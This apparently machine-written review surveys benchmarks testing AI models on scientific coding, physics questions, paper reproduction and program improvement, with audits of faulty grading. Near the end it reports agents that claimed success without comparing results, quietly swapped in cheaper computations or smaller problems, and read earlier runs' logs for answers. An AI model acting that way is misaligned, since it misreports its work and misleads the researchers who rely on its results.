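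The software used for grading also affects the results. Hu and colleagues graded solutions in two environments, and the older one lacked a plotting package that one problem loads, so every solution to that problem failed there. They count a function as correct if it passes in either environment, which added seven to nine correct subproblems for each of the four models they checked.

Contamination could also explain high scores, since the problems have been public since 2024. But a model that had memorised the expected outputs would have passed many of the faulty tests, and these models failed them. They may still have seen the underlying methods many times, as most are in textbooks or well-known papers.

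### Working without the background

When given the background, the best models solve nearly all of the corrected benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra and other later models would probably solve even more. These high scores depend on the background. Without it, GPT-5.5's score fell from 95.1% to 82.6% on subproblems and from 90.6% to 65.6% on main problems. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 87.5% to 51.6% on main problems.

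Hu and colleagues examined 31 subproblems that at least two of three leading models solved only when given scientific background. Some needed a long derivation. For a row of tiny particles held by lasers, each model derived a different description of the system. One left out the stiffness of the laser trap, one doubled it, and one omitted a shift in the particles' frequencies. Other subproblems needed a specialised fact, for example that light scattered straight back transfers twice its own momentum.

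The instructions for a fluid-mechanics problem gave an unusual form of the equations, but all three models used the textbook form. The background prevented this by repeating the given equations next to the step where the model needed them. The mistake is worrying because the equations in new research projects often differ slightly from the familiar ones.

### What SciCode leaves out

Like other function tasks, SciCode doesn't test planning, because scientists chose the problems and divided them into steps. Scoring by main problem rather than by step is stricter but still doesn't test planning, because the model receives the same steps. Testers could measure planning by giving the model the main problem alone.

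The scientists also limited the reference solutions to widely used packages such as NumPy, SciPy and SymPy. This makes grading easier, but it excludes most of the software that computational chemists use. In one quantum-chemistry problem, the model writes its own solver for the Schrödinger equation and the loop that repeats it until the result converges. A chemist would normally configure an established program such as ORCA instead.

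In the usual setup, the model doesn't run its code, so it can't catch errors such as an impossible energy or a curve with the wrong shape. Some of HAL's agents had tools, but running the code could not reveal which sign convention a hidden test expected. The corrected tests remove that obstacle, but Hu and colleagues tested only models that write one function after another, so their results don't show how much an agent would gain from checking its own work.

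## Physics questions with fixed answers and the errors in grading them

In September 2026, a month after Hu and colleagues published their audit of SciCode, a Yale-led team reported similar faults in six benchmarks of physics questions (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*). These benchmarks ask for a number, a formula or a choice from a list, and a model earns credit only if its final answer matches the reference. The team had physicists re-examine 250 questions where graders had rejected a model's answers, drawn from four of the benchmarks, and they found the model at fault in only 12.

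### How the questions are built

A good question of this kind has an answer that a grader can check quickly but a model can't look up or guess. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2025) describes 71 "challenges" that more than 50 physicists wrote from their own research. Each challenge took over 40 hours of expert work on average, and the physicists compare them to the warm-up exercises a professor gives a new graduate student. Some change a published result, some apply a known method to a new system, and others ask for a step a paper left out. The answers to 70 of the challenges are private.

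The only public challenge concerns a quantum code that stores two qubits (units of quantum information) in four to detect errors. In a warm-up question, a circuit prepares two entangled pairs of qubits, using one two-qubit gate for each pair. Each gate has probability p of introducing one of 15 equally likely errors. Three of these leave the pair unchanged, so each pair is correct with probability 1 − 12p/15, and both are correct with probability (1 − 12p/15)². If p is 1%, the result is wrong about 1.6% of the time.

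The next question asks how often the stored information is wrong after the user discards every run in which the code detects an error. A single faulty gate can no longer cause undetected damage, so the failure rate is roughly proportional to p², or about 0.002% at p = 1%. The full challenge uses a different circuit with a fifth qubit. Its answer contains a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials in p, with coefficients such as 32768/253125, which a model is very unlikely to guess.

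CritPt uses code mainly to record the answer. The model first solves the problem in ordinary language and mathematics, then writes its final answer as a Python function. A program checks whether numbers agree within a tolerance that an expert chose, uses algebra software to test whether formulas are equal, and runs functions on test inputs. Numbers with an exact value must by default agree to 12 significant digits, so a model that gave the Ising transition as 2.269185 instead of 2/ln(1+√2) would fail. Testers can also let the model run code while it works. In 2025 this raised GPT-5's score from 5.7% to 10.6%, and adding web search raised it to 12.6%.

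Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, require every answer to be a function written in code. One of the easier problems asks for the frequency of light that has scattered off an electron, which takes a single line of Python. The verifier runs the model's function and the expert's on the same inputs and compares the outputs, so it accepts any equivalent formula without doing algebra. But this limits the physics the benchmark can cover. Chung and colleagues left out problems whose final answer is a tensor, a derivative, an integral or a curved spacetime, because each can take many equivalent forms. For example, the same spacetime has a different formula in each coordinate system.

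The research part of *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from OpenAI, has no single answer to match. Scientists were asked for unpublished problems that would take at least three to five hours to solve. The model writes an analysis, and GPT-5 grades it with a ten-point rubric that covers intermediate steps as well as the conclusion, but not code. Seven points count as a pass.

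| Benchmark | Questions | Form of answer | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt | 71 | number, formula or function | program |
| TPBench | 57, of which 11 are research-level | Python function | program |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 50 | number, choice or formula | program |
| HLE-Physics (from Humanity's Last Exam) | 230 | short answer or choice | model judge |
| FrontierScience, research part | 60 public, a third of them physics | written analysis | model judge with rubric |

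Experts wrote all five benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues audited three of them (CritPt, CMT-Benchmark and HLE-Physics), along with three others that draw on existing exercises and exams (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics). They did not audit the other two expert-written benchmarks, TPBench and FrontierScience, which may have similar faults.

### Model, grader and benchmark errors

Ansari and colleagues sorted the apparent failures into three groups. In a model error, the question and the reference answer are sound, but the model's answer is wrong. In a grader error, the question and the reference answer are also sound, but the grader rejects a correct answer from the model. In a benchmark error, the question or the reference answer is defective.

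A PHYBench question about a rope led to a grader error. Three identical balls, each of weight P, touch each other on a smooth surface and are tied together by a rope around their middles. A fourth identical ball rests on top. The model has to find the tension T in the rope.

The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron. Each lower ball supports the top one with a force N along the line between their centres. The vertical part of that force is N√(2/3), and three such parts carry the weight P, so N = P/√6. The horizontal part, N/√3 = P/(3√2), pushes the lower ball outwards. The rope pulls on each lower ball in two directions 60° apart, which gives an inward force of √3T. Setting the two forces equal gives

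T = P/(3√6).

GPT-5.6 Sol answered T = P/(3√6), and the reference answer was T = (√6/18)P. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of P/(3√6) by √6 gives √6P/18. PHYBench's grading program measures how many edits would turn one formula into the other, and it gave the model's answer a score of zero. TPBench's method would have avoided this mistake because the two formulas return the same number for any weight P.

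Benchmark errors often come from unstated conventions, as in SciCode. One CritPt challenge is to find the lowest energy of a small honeycomb of spins, but the problem doesn't specify whether each spin is ±1 or ±½. Every term in the energy is a product of two spins, so the two answers differ by a factor of four. A CMT-Benchmark question on a quantum version of the Ising model doesn't specify whether the spins form a line or whether the sum counts each pair once or twice, and both affect where the transition occurs.

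Other reference answers were wrong. An HLE-Physics question asks for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, but its reference answer was −√2 instead of 2 − √2. Stanford AI Lab separates wrong answer keys from ambiguous questions. This helps when judging a corrected score, because fixing an answer key doesn't make a question easier, but clarifying the question, as in SciCode, might.

### How the scores changed

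The table gives average accuracy over four attempts (mean@4), except for the original CritPt scores, which Artificial Analysis measured over five.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |

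The largest rise was on PRISM-Physics, where GPT-5.6 Sol's score went from 13.0% to 94.6%. In a sample of 100 PRISM-Physics questions, graders had rejected 74 of the model's answers. Reviewers attributed 48 of these rejections to the grader, 26 to the benchmark and none to the model.

CMT-Benchmark gives the clearest comparison of scores before and after correction. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions, regardless of the model's answers, and found faults in 30, of which they repaired 29 and dropped one. Ansari and colleagues used the same model judge both times, and dropping one question could have added little more than a point. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26-point gain therefore came from the corrected questions and answers, although some of the added wording may have helped the model.

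CritPt was harder to audit because its grading server returns only a total score. Ansari and colleagues could see neither the official answers nor which of the model's answers had failed. Specialists therefore solved 56 of the 70 challenges themselves. They found 21 faulty questions, repaired 19 and dropped the other two.

GPT-5.6 Sol gained 55 points on CritPt, but about 50 of them did not come from clearer wording, because the model scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges before anyone repaired a question. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of this 50-point gain to differences in evaluation. The choice of challenges can explain only a little of it. The original score of 32.3% corresponds to 22.6 correct answers out of 70, and even if all of them had been among the 56 chosen challenges, the score on those would have been 40%.

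Tools may explain some of the rest, since Ansari and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol use them in Codex. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score tripled without tools, though that figure includes the effect of the repairs. Faulty grading is therefore a plausible main cause. But without the individual judgments, nobody outside the CritPt team can tell whether the fault is in the 12-digit rule, the algebra software or the official answers.

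### Weak points in the audit

On HLE-Physics and the three benchmarks built from existing exercises, reviewers checked only questions where the grader had marked GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. On HLE-Physics, the model had up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only questions, and the graders rejected every answer to 98 of them. Reviewers found 86 of those 98 questions faulty, and Ansari and colleagues dropped them. The grader had already accepted one of the model's answers to 104 of the remaining 116 questions.

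This procedure almost guarantees a high score. GPT-5.6 Sol's original 47.3% is equivalent to 95.5 correct answers. If the model had failed all 86 dropped questions in the scored runs, dropping them would have raised its score to 82% (95.5 out of 116), a larger gain than the one reported. Dropping a faulty question is reasonable, but a fair audit would look for faults in the accepted questions too. A model can match a wrong reference answer because it made the same mistake or remembered the answer, and this audit would still count that as a success.

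*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) avoided this bias when selecting 99 physics questions from the same exam and reviewing them all closely. It found a wrong or unphysical reference answer in 16. That is a much lower share than the 86 of 202 in the Yale-led audit, but the two counts differ in scope. The 2026 paper left out multiple-choice questions and counted only bad reference answers, while the audit also counted missing assumptions. Both results suggest that the original HLE-Physics scores are too low, but the size of the error is uncertain.

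The reviewers also found it hard to decide whether the benchmark or the model was at fault. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected cases and disagreed on 56 (29%). On HLE-Physics, 13 of the 24 disagreements were about which was at fault. A third review settled each disagreement. The reviewers were physics PhD students who could see an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced their decisions.

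In the CritPt audit, one specialist handled each challenge and could use AI tools. If the specialist and the model under test relied on the same mistaken argument, the audit would count their two wrong answers as agreement. The benchmarks' makers don't appear to have replied publicly. Zhu and colleagues could remove much of the doubt about CritPt by comparing their private answers with the auditors' 54 answers.

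Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a section on a corrected version of CritPt, which gives some separate support for the CritPt result. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic had experts correct 31 problem statements, and that Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts. Anthropic has an interest in its model scoring well, but two teams working on different versions of the questions both concluded that many of the originals needed correcting.

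### Research calculations with unpublished answers

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer agents on 50 problems from theoretical physics. Contributors often made a problem by changing a calculation in one of their recent papers, so that the method was public but the answer was not. Without AI, a typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. *TheoPhysEval* kept problems that agents could solve, whereas FrontierScience discarded or rewrote problems on which OpenAI's models scored well.

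Code plays a much larger part here than in a TPBench answer. One problem concerns the Page time of a kind of black hole, roughly the time when its radiation starts to carry information back out. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions, but this one is set in four. The agent has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them, taking care near points where they become singular. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, much as models in SciCode used the textbook form of an equation when the problem gave a different form.

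Chandra and colleagues avoided comparing formulas by assigning numerical values to the quantities in a problem and grading the resulting number. They included values for some irrelevant quantities so that the list wouldn't reveal which ones matter. They didn't grade the agent's code. They still later found that two problems didn't fully specify their conventions, and they now accept the different choices the agents made.

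| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $116 |
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 | $95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 | $312 |

Each agent had one run per setting, so small gaps between scores mean little. GPT-6 Astra's 98% is consistent with a true success rate of about 90% on problems like these. With web search, it missed only one problem, which was to recover the equation that produced a plotted curve, and no other agent solved it either.

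Chandra and colleagues at first counted several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and after the corrections the agent's answer was right in every case. This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can be more reliable than a specialist on a single long calculation. But people usually recheck an answer only when it disagrees with the human solution, so errors that the agent and the human solution share may remain. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

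Results differed little between the two settings. Many problems depend on formulas from specialised papers, yet two agents solved 46 of the 50 without looking anything up. Chandra and colleagues conclude from this that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Keeping an answer unpublished prevents a model from recalling it, but the model may still remember most of the method.

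### What a right answer leaves open

Near-perfect scores on such questions show that a physicist who can state a calculation precisely can now give it to a leading agent and expect the right result most of the time, but still can't assume that the reasoning is sound. Yeadon and colleagues examined 237 worked solutions by three models from earlier in 2026. Of the 154 with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. This can happen when errors cancel, or a model may remember the answer. A false step matters little to a physicist who needs only the number, unless somebody later reuses the derivation for a different system.

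The remaining failures were often careless mistakes. In one HLE-Physics question, GPT-5.6 Sol had to add three numbers that describe the symmetry of particle diagrams. In all four attempts, it found the numbers (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals. In a CMT-Benchmark question, it overlooked an explicitly allowed case in which electrons can't move between sites, so the material can't be a superconductor.

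Because experts have already supplied the missing assumptions, the corrected benchmarks also don't test whether an agent would notice a gap and ask about it. Agents need this skill in research because physicists will probably leave out assumptions when instructing them, as specialists often did when writing questions for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark. When a PRISM-Physics question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed, GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the information was insufficient, and the grader marked it wrong. A benchmark could include such questions on purpose and give credit for that reply.

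Chandra and colleagues point out that before physicists can calculate anything, they have to build a theory, decide what to ask of it and turn the question into something they can compute. They report, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. Ansari and colleagues tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and had not fully solved any of them.

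Cost gives a rough idea of how much larger a whole project is than a single problem. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of about $2.30 per problem on TheoPhysEval, while You et al. report an average of $26.91 for the same model on FrontierPhysics. Grading on FrontierPhysics also wrongly fails some attempts.

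## Reproducing published results and improving known methods

In some tests, the agent must reproduce a published study. Much of what a scientist would normally decide is already settled, because the study provides the question, usually the method, and a result that a grader can compare with the agent's. In other tests, the agent gets a working program and a way of scoring it, and must raise the score. Both kinds of task can take an agent hours, but the agent doesn't have to decide what is worth finding out.

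### What the agent gets and what stays hidden

Reproduction tests differ most in how much of the original study the agent receives. CORE-Bench provides a paper's code and data, according to *ResearchClawBench* (2026), so the agent mainly has to get the code running and report the results. PaperBench provides the paper, but the agent must write the code. Some tests also withhold the paper, so the agent must find a method from a description of the problem.

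The table draws on the comparison by You and colleagues and on accounts of three of the benchmarks. 黄 (2026) describes PaperBenchX, a benchmark from the company UniPat AI, in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*. Miao, Jin and colleagues (2026) present their own benchmark, PRL-Bench, in *Advancing and Evaluating AI Agents for Frontier Physics Research*.

| Test | Field | Tasks | Original paper | Grading |
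|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | physics | 30 | given | expert rubric |
| ReplicationBench | astrophysics | 111 | partly withheld | expert rubric and program |
| QMP-Bench | quantum many-body simulation | 100 | given | expert rubric and program |
| PaperBenchX | 12 scientific fields | 93 | given | criteria for three stages of the work |
| PRL-Bench | six fields of physics | 100 | withheld | expert rubric |
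| ResearchClawBench | ten fields | 40 | withheld | expert rubric |

Miao and colleagues list only 20 tasks for PRBench, perhaps because they counted a different version.

A reproduction can go right for several steps and then fail, so most of these tests award partial credit. One ResearchClawBench task concerns hypothetical ultralight particles that would drain a black hole's spin, so a black hole that still spins fast is evidence against some of them. The agent receives thousands of samples of the possible mass and spin of two black holes and must determine which particles the measurements exclude. The rubric gives a weight of 0.20 to reading the samples correctly and 0.30 to producing the exclusion curve for one of the black holes. Further credit depends on using that curve to limit how strongly the particles interact. An agent that handles the data properly but integrates over the wrong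 region still gets some credit.

PaperBenchX scores three stages separately: modelling (whether the agent built the right object), execution (whether it ran the required calculations and kept the evidence), and validation (whether the results support the paper's conclusion). A task counts as fully reproduced only if its total score exceeds 90%.

### An example: eight antennas in a phone

One PaperBenchX task is to reproduce a design for a phone with eight small antennas that work at the same time. Each antenna must reflect little of the power sent to it and leak little of it into the other seven. The agent has to build the structure in HFSS, a program that solves the equations of electromagnetism for a given shape, and then compute the reflection, leakage, efficiency and other properties reported in the paper.

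GPT-6 Astra took 187 rounds of interaction and 2.83 hours. Both of its sets of simulations converged, and the leakage and gain were among the results that passed, but it failed the check of the main performance figures. The agent had copied a key dimension correctly from the paper into its parameter file but never used it in the structure that HFSS simulated.

Such a slip can matter a great deal because an antenna's resonant frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its length. If the missing dimension made a 3.5 GHz antenna 5% too long, the resonance would fall to about 3.33 GHz, outside a band of 3.4 to 3.6 GHz. HFSS would give no warning, because the wrong antenna is still a valid model. As with the uranium dioxide calculation, convergence does not show that the program solved the intended problem. The agent could have caught the mistake by comparing the finished model's dimensions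 with those in the paper.

In another antenna task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to compare three structures. It completed all three calculations, then corrected the direction of a port, where power enters the antenna, but never reran the full workflow with the correction. It also left out a square in the formula for one quantity. It scored 13.2% overall, with zero for validation. A careful student could make either error, but a supervisor, which the agent didn't have, would probably ask which settings produced which results.

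### How often agents succeed

Across the 93 PaperBenchX tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59.08%, and fully reproduced 13 tasks (14%). Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 averaged about 58% and fully reproduced 12 and 11 tasks, respectively. Opus 5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 each fully reproduced seven. Seventy tasks were not fully reproduced by any of the ten configurations. GPT-6 Astra reproduced 13 of the other 23, and other agents reproduced the remaining ten, so the agents' abilities evidently overlap only in part.

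Average scores for modelling and execution were above 60%, compared with about 43% for validation. Mistakes in earlier stages can also lower the validation score, so the gap doesn't by itself show that agents calculate well and judge badly. In the eight-antenna task, a modelling mistake produced wrong final figures, which would have lowered the validation score however well the agent understood the paper's argument.

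Fable 5.1 nearly matched Astra's score with about 113 rounds per task, while Astra used about 349. 黄 argues from this that longer work does not help, but a comparison of two different models can't show how either would do with more or fewer rounds. The logs somewhat better support a narrower point, that agents can spend hours computing the consequences of a wrong set-up. Fable 5 spent 37.1% of its tool time on reconstructing the paper's method and writing code, the largest share among the four models whose logs the benchmark's makers analysed.

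### Papers that cannot be reproduced as written

Every task in PaperBenchX is known to be possible because experts first completed each reproduction within the allowed resources. Building the tasks and scoring rules took more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work, or about ten hours per task. An agent working from an arbitrary journal article may face an impossible task, because authors leave out settings, print wrong signs and deposit incomplete data, such as the materials papers discussed earlier that lacked atomic positions.

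*Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026) deals with these faults before testing any agents. Experts reviewed a collection of papers on computational quantum science and sorted the problems they found into three levels of severity. They corrected the problems they could and excluded one paper they could not repair, which left 59. The cheapest system, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in a harness called DSH, then reproduced about 68% of them. It outperformed every other system that cost less than $7 per task and several that cost ten times as much.

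The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that leading agents can already do this kind of research by themselves once the published record is consistent. An agent reproducing a corrected paper doesn't have to choose a question or a method, or notice the errors in the original. The difference between 68% here and 14% on PaperBenchX also doesn't measure the effect of the corrections, because the papers, software and definitions of success all differ. Running the same agents on the papers before and after correction would measure it.

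Some agents in the quantum study declared success without comparing their result with the paper's. Others replaced the required computation with one that took less computing, or made the problem smaller without mentioning it. A smaller problem can be sensible when computing time is short, but readers need to know about it.

Testing agents against a faulty paper can even reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose an article on the Ising model counts every pair of neighbours once in its formula but twice in its code, and therefore reports a transition temperature of 4.54. An agent that follows the formula gets 2.27 and fails the test, while one that keeps changing its program until it outputs 4.54 passes, although it has reproduced only the error. A good grader would give full marks to an agent that got 2.27 and explained the discrepancy, but a verifier with one reference value can't.

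### Keeping the published answer out of reach

An agent that has the paper could copy the target number from it, so PaperBenchX supplements its scores with experiment records and evidence from independent reruns. Withholding the paper is another defence, though a model may have seen it in training.

PRL-Bench takes its tasks from 100 articles in *Physical Review Letters*, but experts changed the problems so that agents could not simply repeat the printed results. Web search is also switched off. The experts chose articles that depend on theory or computation and left out those that need unavailable data, specialised simulation platforms or very large amounts of computing. They estimate that a doctoral student in the right field would need more than six hours for each task.

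Miao and colleagues tested four harnesses with the same model, GPT-5.4. They built one of the harnesses, PhysMaster, which pursues several approaches to a problem and keeps condensed notes on what it has tried.

| Harness | Average score (of 100) | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 40.99 | $1.72 |
| OpenClaw | 46.20 | $0.82 |
| Codex | 48.62 | $3.85 |
| PhysMaster | 51.08 | $3.51 |

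PhysMaster's lead over Codex is small and uneven. It was well ahead in quantum information (67.95 to 56.13) but behind in condensed matter physics (48.98 to 55.55). Its gains over a basic loop of reasoning and tool use were much larger for weaker models. Qwen-3.5-Plus rose from 18.88 to 36.50, while GPT-5.4 rose from 44.76 to 51.08. This matches the experience with CASCADE in chemistry and suggests that the advantage might shrink further with the GPT-6 models, which Miao and colleagues didn't test.

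GPT-5.4 was also the judge. Any tendency to favour its own work should affect all four harnesses in the table about equally, but it could distort comparisons with other models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 47.94 in PhysMaster. As in TheoPhysEval, a model may still remember the method of a well-known article.

ResearchClawBench also hides the target paper, but supplies related literature and the raw data. A score of 50 means the agent's work matches the paper, and higher scores mean it surpasses the paper. The best of the seven agents in the original study, Claude Code, averaged 21.5. Taking the highest score on each task from any agent raised the average to only 24.6. *Chinese AI agent outperforms Anthropic’s Claude Code in autonomous research* (Bela, 2026) reported in July that Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine had taken the lead, though it still couldn't make new discoveries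 reliably.

Hiding the paper makes grading harder. In ResearchClawBench, one of the most common failures was a mismatch between the agent's experimental procedure and the paper's. Some of these agents surely chose poor procedures, but because the rubric comes from a single paper, an agent that answers the question with a different, equally sound method may also lose points.

Agents can also find answers they were not meant to see. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, built a test in which agents do experiments in a simulator to discover its hidden rules. In early runs, some agents could see old logs or shared folders, and they tried to read about previous attempts instead of experimenting. Reading a predecessor's notes is good practice in ordinary research, but here it meant the runs were no longer independent, so ARIA isolated them and restricted the agents' memory.

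### REE: beating an expert's program

Improvement tasks avoid much of this trouble because there is no final answer to copy. *REE* (Research Entrance Exam), released in November 2026, is among the broadest tests of this kind, with 100 problems in 23 domains across five scientific areas. Every problem comes from active research, and experts in the field reviewed each one (Xuan, 2026). The agent receives a working starter program and has up to 12 hours to improve it. REE then compares the result with an established expert solution run under comparable conditions.

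During those 12 hours, the agent can edit or replace the whole program and test its changes on development data. The final score comes from a separate set of hidden test cases, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). The agent wins a problem if its program scores higher than the expert's.

| Agent | Problems on which it beat the expert solution |
|---|---|
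| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86 of 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81 of 100 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67 of 100 |
| Grok 4.7 | 61 of 100 |

The two leaders outperformed expert solutions in all five areas, so one easy field doesn't account for the result. On average, both passed the expert solution within the first two hours. Each agent had only one run per problem, so the five-win gap between Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol could easily be chance.

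### Putting different problems on one scale

REE has to combine scores from problems that measure different things. One program might predict energies and another might sort images of cells, and nobody can average kilojoules with percentages. Test builders solve this by measuring every result against reference points on the same problem. Suppose a starter program predicts reaction energies with an average error of 10 kJ/mol, the expert's program has an error of 4, and the agent gets it down to 3. On a scale where the starter scores 0 and the expert scores 100, the agent scores

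100 × (10 − 3)/(10 − 4) ≈ 117.

The size of the agent's lead on such a scale depends on the starter. If the starter had been much worse, with an error of 40, the same improvement from 4 to 3 would score 100 × 37/36, or about 103. The 17-point lead would shrink to three points even though the agent's program was no worse. Counting wins avoids this problem, because an error of 3 beats an error of 4 whatever the starter's error, but a narrow win then counts as much as a large one. On REE's scale, Claude beat the expert by more than five points on 72 problems, so 14 of its 86 wins were by smaller margins.

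Other tests use different reference points. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, a score of 0.5 corresponds to the reference value, which for some tasks comes from a published design. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which covers software, machine learning, physical engineering and scientific computing, measures progress from a baseline towards a ceiling set for each task. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average on OWE-Bench, at 54.6%, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 41.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol 41.2%.

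These figures don't contradict REE, because the tasks are different. But the same models can beat an established method most of the time on one test and cover less than half of the distance to the ceiling on another, so beating an expert solution doesn't necessarily mean that little room for improvement remains. OWE-Bench also gives some idea of how much results vary between runs, which REE cannot. Opus 5.5's score rises from 41.6% to 58.4% when the best of eight attempts is counted for each task.

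### Where the improvements come from

The best REE solutions mostly tailored or combined established methods. This is a large part of ordinary scientific work and is useful to a research group that needs a better program for its data, but it doesn't require a new idea. Beating an "expert solution", which is a program, also doesn't show that an agent can beat an expert. Whoever developed the established method may have wanted it to work on many kinds of data or to be easy to explain, while the agent could adapt everything to one problem. Even Grok 4.7, in last place, won 61 times, which suggests that many of the expert solutions could be improved considerably. A specialist with the same starter program, the same score and 12 free hours might have beaten many of them too. RE-Bench compared agents with people in this way in machine learning, and a similar comparison would tell us more about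 REE.

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on AGENT4SCI, a set of 20 scientific machine-learning benchmarks in 11 domains. Agents improved on the best published result on every benchmark. Claude Opus achieved a mean relative improvement of 10.4%, which would reduce an error of 4.00 to about 3.58. Almost all of the gains came from familiar machine-learning engineering rather than insight into the science. The agents also misjudged how novel their work was, left available resources unused and soon limited themselves to small adjustments to one approach.

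Leading agents can now improve much scientific software when they have a score to aim at, and these two studies agree closely enough that this finding seems solid. In a 2026 *Nature* article cited by *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues at Google describe an AI system that helps scientists write expert-level "empirical software", meaning programs designed to optimise a measurable objective. AlphaEvolve applies the same principle to mathematical objects. NatureBench turns published studies into 90 tasks, 13 of them in physics, without giving the agent the original paper. A program checks the results, with no expert rubric or graded manuscript, so NatureBench also tests work whose success can be measured automatically.

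### What a given metric contributes

A metric is a rule that turns a program's output into a score. An agent can use it to choose between versions of the program hundreds of times a day, which a scientist would otherwise have to do. Someone must first decide what "better" means for the problem, and the choice isn't always obvious.

An agent told to minimise average error can get a higher score by choosing a method that picks the wrong crystal structure. For example, if structures A and B have true energies of 0 and 10 meV per atom, A is the stable one. A method that overestimates both energies by 30 meV per atom still ranks them correctly. Another method that gives 8 meV for A and 2 meV for B has an average error of only 8 meV, but it ranks them incorrectly. The agent would choose the second method, although a chemist who wanted to know which structure forms would be better off with the first.

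A chemist who knows what the energies are for would instead score the difference between the two structures. REE and AGENT4SCI give the agent the results of such decisions, along with a starter program or published benchmark that shows the problem is worthwhile and tractable. Their scores are therefore good evidence that an agent can pursue a stated objective, but much weaker evidence that it could have formulated the objective itself.

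### Can agents win by exploiting the metric?

An agent can raise a program's score without cheating and without making the program more useful. If it writes 100 equally good programs and the development score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring program will appear about 2.5 points better than it is, because the agent picked the luckiest of the 100. REE's hidden test cases remove this bias as long as the agent gets no feedback from them.

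Testing on hidden cases doesn't correct for flaws that those cases share with the development data. If one laboratory took all the images in both sets with the same microscope, a program can score well by relying on a quirk of that microscope, and it may be useless to another laboratory. Xuan uses the word "tailoring" for many of the winning solutions, which could include relying on such quirks as well as sound adaptation to the science. Running the finished programs on data from a new source would help to distinguish the two.

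Sometimes the metric also leaves out a requirement. If a simulation is scored only on speed, the agent has an incentive to use a coarser grid, and a design scored only on performance may be impossible to build. *PhysDesignBench* guards against this by separately recording whether a design is valid, whether it meets its engineering targets (within 5%) and how well it scores.

Deliberate cheating seems to have played little part in the AGENT4SCI results, since Zhong and colleagues report that no Claude Opus run was flagged for academic misconduct. The shortcuts in the quantum reproduction study and ARIA's simulator show why such checks are still necessary. On REE, exploitation would most likely take the subtler form of a program that overfits one dataset. Scientists who try to use the program on their own data are best placed to spot this.

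## Open-ended projects judged against scientists' standards

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 brief agents the way a scientist usually briefs a new student, with an aim and some background but no score to raise and no published result to match. Both require a paper at the end. FrontierPhysics uses projects that its contributors had already finished, so they could compare an agent's numbers with their own. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead asked scientists for research directions that nobody had yet pursued and the conditions a good paper would have to meet.

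### FrontierPhysics: a supervisor's brief and ten hours

Each of the 56 FrontierPhysics tasks starts with a brief like the one a supervisor might write at the beginning of a project. The agent gets any data or software it needs and has up to ten hours to hand in numerical results and a paper.

The project on strontium atoms shows how much the brief leaves open. The agent has to find the laser setting at which a long chain of atoms becomes ordered, but the simulated apparatus holds at most three atoms. The agent therefore has to build a model from its measurements and use it to simulate longer chains. The simplest model is not accurate enough, because the force between neighbouring atoms is not much stronger than the effect of the laser.

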